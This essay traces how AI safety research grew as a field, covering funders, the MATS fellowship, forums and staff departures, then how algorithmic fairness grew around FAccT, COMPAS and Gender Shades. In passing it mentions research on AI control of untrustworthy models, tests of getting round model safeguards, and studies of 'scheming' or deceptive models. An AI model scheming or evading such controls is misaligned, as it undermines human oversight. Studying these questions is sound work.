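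The US Navy had awarded $7.5 million for moral robots only a year earlier, so the size of the first big grant does not explain why alignment grew so much more than machine ethics. But the Navy funded a single team, while the Future of Life Institute funded 37. Alignment researchers also soon had a donor who kept giving.

That donor was Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which mostly spends the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It added about $1 million to the 2015 grants. In 2016 it made AI safety a focus area and gave about $5.5 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell leads at Berkeley. Students at CHAI could earn a doctorate from a leading computer science department, which MIRI could not offer. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as Russell's student, had his own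 alignment group at MIT by 2021.

Larger grants followed in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, in a grant that came with a board seat, and gave MIRI $3.75 million. It began annual fellowships for doctoral students in 2018 and put $55 million into a policy centre at Georgetown University in 2019. Most of this money arrived before the field had a commercial product. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a catalogue of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, supports the view that money and research attention tend to arrive years apart.

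### A billion dollars a year

Transformer put Coefficient Giving's spending on "navigating transformative AI" at more than $205 million between January 2024 and late 2025. That figure is out of date and was probably too low at the time. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Commitments can run for several years and public databases lag behind them, which may explain some of the gap between Transformer's figure and Coefficient Giving's.

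The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented the debate method. Redwood Research, a non-profit known for its work on AI control, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. Coefficient Giving thinks powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and that an organisation can do more with money now than in two years. It says its own staff time is the main limit on its grants.

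Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a small grant-making platform updates regularly, estimates what 13 funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The largest are:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mostly Tuna and Moskovitz's money |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI |
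| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Adviser to wealthy donors |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Pool of over a dozen donors; takes no money from major AI companies |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Tallinn's money, joined by Moskovitz's in 2026 |
| All 13 funders | about $566m | about $1.85bn | |

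The totals are rough because they count some money twice when one funder passes it to another, and because Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure includes a fund for other catastrophic risks. Several of the 2026 figures are hoped-for amounts. Longview's $200 million figure comes from hiring materials it has since taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its safety grants by November.

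Even so, the field has more large donors than it had a year ago. By these figures, Coefficient Giving's share of the total fell from about 72 percent to 54 percent. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Since then, the German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years, but he had already been funding the field since 2023.

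Some non-profits have reduced their risk by raising money from several donors. The research organisation FAR.AI raised over $30 million in 2025 from donors that included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). AI companies have given much less through their joint fund, which developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at just over $10 million. Manifund thinks it is winding down.

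### Companies and governments as employers

DeepMind and OpenAI employed safety researchers well before they had many products to sell. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told the publication Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, and that this was probably harder now. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and started Anthropic in 2021. Within a few years, these three companies offered salaries and computing power that universities could not match.

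Employers also wanted control over what their researchers published, especially from about 2022. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers before release, and said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Researchers began to avoid projects that they did not expect to pass this review. This is one person's account, but it describes a restriction on research that a count of researchers would not show.

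Governments began employing AI safety researchers in 2023. Britain set up a taskforce on the most capable models and turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of its summit at Bletchley Park that November. The United States created its own institute. The British institute tests companies' models, does its own research and funds other people's. Its Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and charities.

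### How many people work on AI safety

A widely used public estimate from September 2025 gives about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same researcher estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. He found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and guessed how many of their staff worked on safety.

Such headcounts are imprecise. The list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other, and counts Roman Yampolskiy as an organisation with one employee. Readers pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, and a member of CHAI thought CHAI had about 18 technical researchers, not the 10 listed. Someone at a Cambridge centre said that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people attributed to it worked on the relevant risks. The list also leaves out academics who work on safety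 without calling themselves safety researchers, which is probably its biggest omission.

In a March Bloomberg article, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) tried to count the safety staff at AI companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the count found roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mentat objects that the count leaves "safety" undefined. It might include both people who filter abusive prompts and people who study deceptive models.

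The September 2025 list included only 25 people at OpenAI, 15 of them technical. OpenAI almost certainly did not hire 175 safety staff in six months, so the two counts must be based on very different definitions. Replacing the list's 105 people at the same companies with Olson's figure raises the total from about 1,100 to nearly 1,400. That is probably the best available number for people at identifiable safety organisations and teams, but the field could plausibly be twice as large.

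The Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's centre at Oxford, closed in 2024. MIRI wound down most of its technical research that year and turned to advocacy. These were the two organisations most closely associated with the field's origins, and its continued growth without relying on either is good evidence that it will last.

### Forums, career advice and prizes

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues studied how the field recruits people. They looked at online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the work as an ethnography, meaning that the researchers observed a community's habits instead of surveying its members.

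Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of deciding what is true. Two of its sources are effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter a great deal. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the community's forums, takes a job at an AI company to reduce the risks of AI, and gradually sees the same community influencing companies, universities and governments. The study explains well how someone might be drawn in, but an ethnography cannot measure how many people joined this way. Ordinary university interest has also grown since the study, which may have made this path less typical.

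Career advice comes mainly from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit linked to effective altruism that runs a job board for the field. Prizes let donors pay people they have never met. The first AI Alignment Prize began in late 2017. By September 2026, a fund for research on corrigibility (whether an AI system will accept correction) had paid out $75,000 for existing work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a much larger prize, mainly for diplomacy rather than research. It will give between $5 million and $20 million to whoever gets rival AI companies to inspect one another's security.

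Courses reach more people than prizes do. BlueDot Impact, which started in 2022, teaches online courses and now also makes grants. Longterm Wiki reports that 37 percent of its 2022 participants work full-time in AI safety. By November 2026 BlueDot had paid for 95 people to change careers, at an average of nearly $60,000. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot and transferred its own career-change programme to BlueDot in September.

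### The MATS programme

MATS, originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is the nearest thing the field has to a graduate school. It places newcomers with experienced mentors for about three months, and some stay for another six months or more. MATS's *Summer 2022* page lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors for its first full-scale programme, and its *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows get free housing, and for summer 2027 MATS is offering a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing. In 2026 it began running three programmes a year and announced new tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations (MATS, 2026).

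Transformer reported that applications to MATS had risen roughly twentyfold in three years, but other figures suggest a smaller increase. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, an analysis of its admissions, reports about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. Longterm Wiki gives 461 for summer 2023, which implies growth of just under fivefold. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by a field-builder who helped to expand MATS, gives a growth rate of 1.8 times a year, or about 5.8 times over three years. The twentyfold figure may start from an unusually small round or combine several rounds.

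The selection process itself shows what the field wants from a newcomer. A language model first screened out people who clearly fell short. For the largest group, those applying to do experiments, language models then graded research skills, technical skills and soft skills, and MATS combined the grades:

score = 0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills.

It multiplied the research grade by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the projects applied for, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and by 0.6 if it was distant. Suppose an applicant gets 80 out of 100 for research, 70 for technical skills and 60 for soft skills. With directly relevant experience, the score is 40 + 24.5 + 9 = 73.5. With distant experience, the first term drops to 24 and the score to 57.5. The top 600 or so applicants went through to the mentors, who ranked the people they wanted. MATS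 made about 120 offers, or about one for every 18 applicants, and 108 people accepted.

A good researcher from another discipline could therefore be at a large disadvantage. MATS does encourage such people to apply, and it is normal for employers to give weight to relevant experience. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that the application also asked people to rank the risks from AI and scored how closely their order matched a reference order. MATS wanted to know whether applicants had the right reasons for working on safety. People who have thought about the subject may score well on such a question, but so will people who have read the same forums as the examiners.

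MATS says that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in alignment, transparency or security. Nobody knows how many would have done so without the program, and people who apply for a safety fellowship were presumably already heading into such work. MATS warns that its alumni survey is voluntary and heavily overrepresents successful and engaged alumni.

The number of jobs and supervisors in the field has grown more slowly than the number of applicants. *AI safety undervalues founders* estimates that the number of researchers MATS places grows by a factor of only 1.25 a year. The essay blames funders for holding back young organisations, and cites an influential 2022 memo that warned against building a mass movement because it might lower the quality of the work. The essay argues that grant-makers and second-stage programmes can keep their standards high however many people apply. That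 seems right about admissions but less convincing about mentors, because a programme that goes from 7 mentors to 100 in four years has to accept some who are fairly new to the field.

### From web forums to conference tracks

For years alignment researchers published mostly on two websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a discussion forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts. *From paperclips to bombs* describes how its moderators read each newcomer's first contribution and its users vote posts up or down. The Alignment Forum is more selective. Anyone can read it, but to post there directly, even people who work in alignment have to earn the trust of existing members, usually by writing good material on LessWrong first.

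The two forums serve partly as a journal. Researchers get detailed comments within days, often from the people best able to give them. But a forum post does little for a professor outside the community, because a hiring committee will not count it. In 2023, Krueger reported asking safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine-learning conferences. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

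*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reported that AI safety had no independent conference in 2021, only workshops and panels at larger ones. FAR.AI has since run alignment workshops that people attend by invitation or after registering interest. More than 300 researchers came to the one before NeurIPS in December 2025. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) lists speakers from the three leading companies, the British institute and universities in several countries, including Peking University. The programme also included a panel of the field's main funders. A student could meet a supervisor, an employer and a donor there in two days, which is roughly what Frickel and Gross mean by recruiting places.

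Ordinary peer-reviewed venues also opened to alignment research. AAAI's 2025 conference had a special track on AI alignment, and its papers fill a 586-page proceedings issue (AAAI, 2025), which would be roughly 65 papers at about nine pages each. The 2026 conference also had an alignment track. Reviewers for such a track know the subject, and computer science departments recognise the publications, so doctoral students no longer have to choose between reaching the field's audience and pursuing an academic career.

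The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), led by Russell, comes closest to giving the field its own conference. It held its first meeting in Paris in February 2025 and its second a year later. Its name is meant to bring together safety researchers and people who study present harms such as discrimination. The association still depends on donors, including the Future of Life Institute, which gave it $1.95 million in 2025. After only two meetings, it is too early to tell whether researchers will feel they have to publish there.

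### The collapse of FTX

The field suddenly lost a large source of funding in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, had started the FTX Future Fund that February with plans to give away at least $100 million in its first year, partly for AI safety. After the collapse, the fund's staff resigned and warned grantees that they might never get the money they were expecting. The fund's essay competition, which offered a top prize of $1.5 million for arguments that would change its staff's views on AI, also ended.

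Open Philanthropy and Tallinn were still giving, and many projects turned to them. Open Philanthropy ran its own essay contest on AI in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes. Of the 14 technical groups in the September 2025 headcount that began in 2022, 13 were still active. That count understates the damage, because a group that closed within months would probably not have been listed, and nobody has counted the individuals who gave up. The field kept its older donors, but the collapse left it more dependent on the largest of them.

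FTX and its sister company had also led a large investment in Anthropic earlier in 2022. Anthropic kept the money after FTX went bankrupt. The bankruptcy administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay FTX's customers.

### Departures from the companies

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a "superalignment" team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Senior Safety Researchers Departing AI Labs* (2026) records that Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". He continued the same kind of research at Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI earlier, had founded a non-profit and then moved to the US government's AI Safety Institute.

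The departures continued, and by 2026 staff were leaving Anthropic too. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that safety researchers had publicly left both companies within one week in February. On 9 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and his post spread widely. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) added that Anthropic had removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. Others had resigned with similar warnings, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, pointed out that this time important staff still at the company publicly agreed.

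Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to AI risk surged. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

Most of the well-known leavers have stayed in the field, although junior ones are harder to track. They could stay because the field had other employers. Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind on the day Coxon resigned, apparently by coincidence. The project offers founders between $200,000 and more than $200 million for new safety organisations, and Coefficient Giving particularly hoped to attract people who worked at the leading AI companies.

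The companies have also kept hiring safety staff, so the work continues after a team is disbanded, but different people decide what it covers. A separate team with its own leader and computing budget can pursue a problem that may not matter for five years. Researchers attached to a product will find such work harder to justify.

### The renamed institutes

The British and US governments both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary complained that people had used security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

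The officials who dropped the word "safety" apparently still wanted most of the technical research. In Britain it continued with little visible change. At the December 2025 workshop, the institute's staff presented experiments on controlling untrustworthy models, a study of AI persuasion with nearly 100,000 participants, and tests of how long it took to get round models' safeguards. The institute opened its fund for alignment research after it was renamed. The American centre lost more of its public role, but it is now working with two US research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, on AI Forge, a programme that pays universities for research on interpretability, control and robustness in awards of about $1.5 million.

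Research on bias did worse, at least in Britain. The government explicitly removed it from the institute's remit, so people who want AI safety to include social harms lost a possible employer.

### Insularity and the case for speed

Transformer's article argues in detail that the field is too closed. Its researchers train on programmes, work at non-profits and publish on forums that a small circle of donors supports, and many of them live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London and socialise mainly with one another. In those conditions, a few ideas can become dominant without much outside scrutiny. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so its criticism comes from inside that circle. Insularity also came up in interviews with 17 AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, according to Longterm Wiki's summary.

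Academics who study language have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers, ignore the established conferences and rediscover existing methods. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the British institute, compared research on "scheming" AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes to sign. The ape researchers wanted the animals to have language and read too much into a few striking examples. Summerfield and colleagues wanted stricter evidence because they took the risk of scheming seriously.

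Defenders of these practices say the field cannot wait. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world". Someone who expects machines of human-level intelligence within two years has little reason to spend six months on a paper. Hiring someone whom colleagues already know is also quicker. Outsiders cannot study the inside of a closed model, so much of the best work requires a job at the company or friends there. Defenders can add that peer review in machine learning is not very good, and that overworked reviewers now leave some of it to chatbots.

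Speed is a good argument for preprints and forum posts, but it doesn't explain why the people who comment on them should come from the same community. A lab could pay three sceptical statisticians to read a report in a week, and the fee would be small relative to the field's present budgets. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes something similar, with rules on sharing research materials and disclosing the results of adversarial tests, so that outsiders can check a claim without trusting its author.

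The argument from model access is stronger, but it supports being close to companies rather than to friends. The companies' advantage in access may also be partly perceived, since some of their employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics. The British institute gets access to unreleased models while the government pays its staff. Companies have also sometimes given access to non-profits such as Redwood and METR, though on terms that the companies set.

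The charge has also become less true of the field as a whole. Most safety papers at large machine-learning conferences now come from researchers with no visible connection to the dedicated organisations or their funders. A smaller group still controls the forums, fellowships and biggest grants, which influence what newcomers regard as important.

If Coefficient Giving stopped giving, the other 12 funders in Manifund's bulletin would still expect to provide about $850 million in 2026. Without the OpenAI Foundation's unpublished grants and Moskovitz's $29 million contribution to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the figure would be about $570 million, roughly what all of them together gave in 2025. The field could probably survive on that, though many organisations would close, especially the training programmes. It would then depend more on AI companies for jobs and, if the OpenAI Foundation's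 plans go ahead, for grants. Coefficient Giving seems aware that such money can create conflicts of interest. It has begun investing in AI safety and biosecurity companies, but by default it donates the shares to a malaria charity so that it has no financial interest in firms its policy grants might affect.

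## Algorithmic fairness: from a workshop to the FAccT conference

The first workshop on algorithmic fairness took place in December 2014, the month MIRI announced its research agenda. Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised the one-day meeting at NeurIPS in Montreal. They were interested in programs that help decide who gets a job, a loan or bail, and may treat some groups of people worse than others. Banks, employers and courts already used such programs, so the organisers did not have to convince anyone that they would one day exist. Within two years the field also had several measures of unfairness that a student could calculate in an afternoon.

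### From FAT/ML to FAccT

The workshop was called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, or FAT/ML. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) lists later editions in 2015 and 2018 at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, and in 2017 at KDD, a data-mining conference. Other researchers ran similar workshops on recommender systems, language processing and data transparency.

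In February 2018 these groups met at New York University's law school for a conference called FAT\*, pronounced "FAT star". Benthall explains in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* that the asterisk was a programmer's wildcard, meaning that the conference covered more than machine learning. The keynote speakers were Latanya Sweeney, who directed a data privacy laboratory at Harvard, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor.

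The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, adopted the conference in 2019. The conference's proceedings then appeared in a library that computer science departments already trusted. The present name, FAccT, dates from 25 January 2020 according to the by-laws, FAccT (2023), but the conference's website dates it to just after the 2020 conference, which ran from 27 to 30 January according to dblp. The committee presumably agreed on the name before the conference and started using it afterwards.

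| Year | Place | Submissions | Accepted | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | New York | – | 17 | over 450 expected |
| 2019 | Atlanta | – | – | more than 500 |
| 2024 | Rio de Janeiro | 725 | about 175 (24.1%) | – |
| 2025 | Athens | 812 | 218 (26.8%) | more than 500 expected |
| 2026 | Montreal | 985 | 325 (33%) | – |

The recent submission figures come from the programme chairs' annual accounts (FAccT, 2025, 2026). Attendance figures come mostly from press releases: FAccT for 2018, Georgia Tech's *Fairness in Machine Learning Conference Comes to Atlanta* for 2019, and ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* for 2025. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) counted 224 papers and extended abstracts across the first four conferences, about 100 fewer than the 2026 conference alone accepted.

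Much of the jump in acceptances in 2026 probably came from a new rule that gave some authors about three and a half weeks to revise their papers. Reviewers accepted 109 papers outright, and 216 of the 304 sent back for revision were then accepted. The reviewers were under strain, since their number fell from almost 700 to 640 while submissions rose by 21 percent. If the press releases are roughly right, FAccT has grown more as a place to publish than as a meeting, because attendance has risen far less than the number of papers.

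AAAI and ACM held the first conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) three weeks before the first FAT*, alongside AAAI's annual conference in New Orleans. AIES later moved to its own dates and places, and it still runs. It covered machine ethics, value alignment and the politics of an AI race as well as bias. But it did not grow out of a workshop whose members already shared a set of problems, and a fairness researcher with a good paper will usually think of FAccT first. FAccT's organisers chose a narrower scope. In their published strategic plan, they promise a "big tent" but exclude work without deep engagement with society and work on purely hypothetical problems. The second exclusion would rule out much of the early writing on superintelligence.

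### Ways to measure unfairness

American employment law supplied one measure of fairness before the field existed. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a hiring procedure has an adverse impact if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If a program picks 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, so the program fails the test.

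Computer scientists added their own definitions of fairness. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues proposed that a program should treat similar people similarly. This requires a measure of how similar two people are for a given task, and choosing that measure is the hardest part. In 2016 Hardt and two colleagues proposed that error rates should be equal across groups. For example, among people who would repay a loan, a lender's program should turn down the same share of each group. Laufer and colleagues found that the 2016 paper was the most cited in the part of the literature that combines fairness with machine learning.

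Newcomers also had data to practise on. Of the 75 early FAccT papers that used an existing public dataset, 14 used Adult Income, which comes from the American census, 13 used court records about the COMPAS risk score, and 8 used a set of German credit records. A student could download one of these datasets, train a program on it, measure the gap between groups, and propose a way to shrink it. Reviewers could then compare the result with earlier ones. Barocas, Hardt and Arvind Narayanan began putting a textbook online in 2018. Machine ethicists still lacked standard tests in 2020, when Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed the field.

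### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of its use in Broward County, Florida, where judges saw the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. Julia Angwin and three colleagues compared the scores of several thousand defendants with their criminal records over the next two years, counting a new arrest as reoffending and a score of 5 or more as higher risk.

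| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a lower-risk score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score, and white defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black ones to have a lower-risk score. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, pointed to the last row, which shows that defendants with a higher-risk score reoffended at nearly the same rate whatever their race. It argued that a judge who relied on the score was therefore not treating Black defendants more harshly than the evidence justified.

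Both sides had their arithmetic right. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, explained why in a paper that she presented at FAT/ML that autumn. For any one group of defendants, define:

- p, the base rate: the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of people who reoffend but had a low-risk label.
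- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of people who do not reoffend but had a high-risk label.

Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of N defendants, pN reoffend, and the score correctly labels (1 − FNR)pN of them high-risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly labeled high-risk, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

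Take two groups of 1,000 defendants. In both, 80% of the people labelled high-risk reoffend (a PPV of 0.8), and 20% of the people who reoffend were not labelled high-risk (an FNR of 0.2). In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend. Of these, 400 have the high-risk label, as do 100 of the 500 who do not reoffend, which gives a false positive rate of 0.20. In the second group the base rate is 0.2, so 200 people reoffend. Of these, 160 have the label, as do 40 of the 800 who do not reoffend, which gives a false positive rate of 0.05. Someone who does not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in the first group as in the second, even though PPV and FNR are the same in both.

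Raising the second group's false positive rate to 0.20 as well, with the same FNR, would lower its PPV to 0.5, so half of its high-risk labels would be wrong. When base rates differ, the three measures cannot all be equal across the groups unless the score never wrongly labels anyone high-risk. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result for continuous scores in the same year.

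The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of ProPublica's finding came from the base rates. If COMPAS had had a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 for both races, the false positive rates would have been about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants, which accounts for most of the gap ProPublica found. The rest comes from differences in PPV and FNR, mainly because COMPAS missed a larger share of the white defendants who reoffended.

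The theorem does not settle which measure matters most. ProPublica looked at the score from the position of a defendant who would not reoffend, and Northpointe from that of a judge who does not know whether the defendant will. Some statisticians think error rates are a poor measure of discrimination because they change with the mix of people in a group, even if the program treats each person identically. Defenders of ProPublica can answer that the base rates are suspect. The police do not arrest everyone who commits a crime, and if they patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, data on new arrests will exaggerate the difference in reoffending between the groups.

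The dispute was close to ideal for the field because it concerned people in jail, the data were public, and it produced a short theorem that raised questions for lawyers and philosophers to debate.

### The Gender Shades audit

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, presented *Gender Shades* at the first FAT* conference in 2018. They tested three commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a person in a photograph is male or female.

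Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each face by gender and skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology that they divided into lighter and darker halves. Then they calculated the error rate for each combination.

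| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Microsoft's program had an overall error rate of 6.3 percent, but it was wrong about one in five darker-skinned women. Comparing only men with women, or only lighter skin with darker, would also have understated the problem.

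The obvious response for the companies was to improve their programs. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a paper at AIES in 2019. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5 percent at Microsoft, 4 percent at Face++ and 17 percent at IBM. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, had a rate of 31 percent. Amazon objected that guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising a particular person. That was true, but later that year the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that many made more false matches for Black and Asian faces.

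The two best paper awards at the 2018 conference went to a study of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy and to a case study by Chouldechova and colleagues of a program that helps screen calls about child abuse near Pittsburgh. *Gender Shades* won neither, but its audit was easy to copy. Another researcher could choose a different product, collect a balanced sample and report the errors for each group, without access to the company's code.

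### Foundations, institutes and employers

No single donor played the role in algorithmic fairness that Open Philanthropy played in alignment. The first FAT* conference received money from the MacArthur Foundation, Google, Facebook, the software company H2O.ai and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. The initiative was a $27 million fund that the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the investor Reid Hoffman and others had set up in 2017, with Harvard and MIT as its main academic partners. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon each promised up to $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI. These sums are similar in size to the early grants in alignment.

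Two institutes in New York gave social scientists and lawyers a place to work on the subject. danah boyd, a Microsoft researcher, founded Data & Society in 2014. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker started the AI Now Institute, which later became independent, at New York University in 2017. Most fairness researchers, though, have held ordinary university posts in computer science, information science, law, sociology or philosophy. Barocas, who chaired the 2018 conference, taught at Cornell. Students could do doctorates on fairness in departments whose survival did not depend on the field.

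FAccT's organisers have tried to accommodate these departments' different publishing habits. Authors from disciplines that expect journal articles may present a paper without publishing it in the proceedings, and in 2025 eleven papers appeared only as abstracts.

Companies were the other large employer, both in research groups and in the responsible AI teams set up to review products. Microsoft lists 17 accepted papers at FAccT 2022 and nine people on the conference's steering committee. One of them, Chouldechova, was also on the smaller executive committee. The list shows how hard it was to separate the people who studied the companies from those on their payroll, although it does not mean that Microsoft controlled nine votes, since some of the other eight also had university posts.

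### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

In 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. With several colleagues, they had written a paper for FAccT on the dangers of large language models, including bias, energy use and readers' tendency to mistake fluent text for understanding. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She objected, and in December she lost her job. VentureBeat (2020) reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said she had offered to resign, which Gebru and Mitchell denied. Gebru said the company had fired her over an email to colleagues that complained, among other things, about its lack of progress on diversity.

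Some academics refused to review Google's papers in protest. This was a serious threat because conferences depend on volunteer reviewers and Google contributed more papers to AI conferences than any other organisation. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reported that the company dismissed Mitchell too in February. A Google spokeswoman quoted in Times Higher Education's *Google whacked* said that Mitchell had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data.

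A little over a week later, FAccT suspended Google as a sponsor. Michael Ekstrand, an organiser, told VentureBeat that the executive committee had decided Google's sponsorship was not in the conference's best interests that year. The disputed paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, appeared at FAccT in March 2021 and became one of the field's best-known publications.

The suspension was limited. DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, was still listed as a sponsor for 2021. That year's conference was also entirely online, which made losing a sponsor less costly. In 2025 Google DeepMind was a sponsor, and one of its researchers, Kristian Lum, gave a keynote.

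Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute a year after leaving, with $3.7 million from the MacArthur and Ford foundations and others. The quarrel led to a small independent employer, and it gave fairness researchers at other companies good reason to wonder which results they would be allowed to publish. But the conference did not split, and company researchers kept submitting papers to it.

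### Narrow mathematics and corporate money

Members of the field have studied it unusually often. Laufer and colleagues classified the papers from the first four conferences and sent a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, of whom 60 replied. Of the papers, 69 percent addressed fairness, 26 percent accountability and 26 percent transparency. Most of the fairness papers compared outcomes between groups, and few examined whether a procedure was fair. Work on accountability mainly proposed auditing tools and industry standards, with little discussion of regulation. Respondents rated the development of algorithms fairly high for intellectual merit but lower for its effect on the world.

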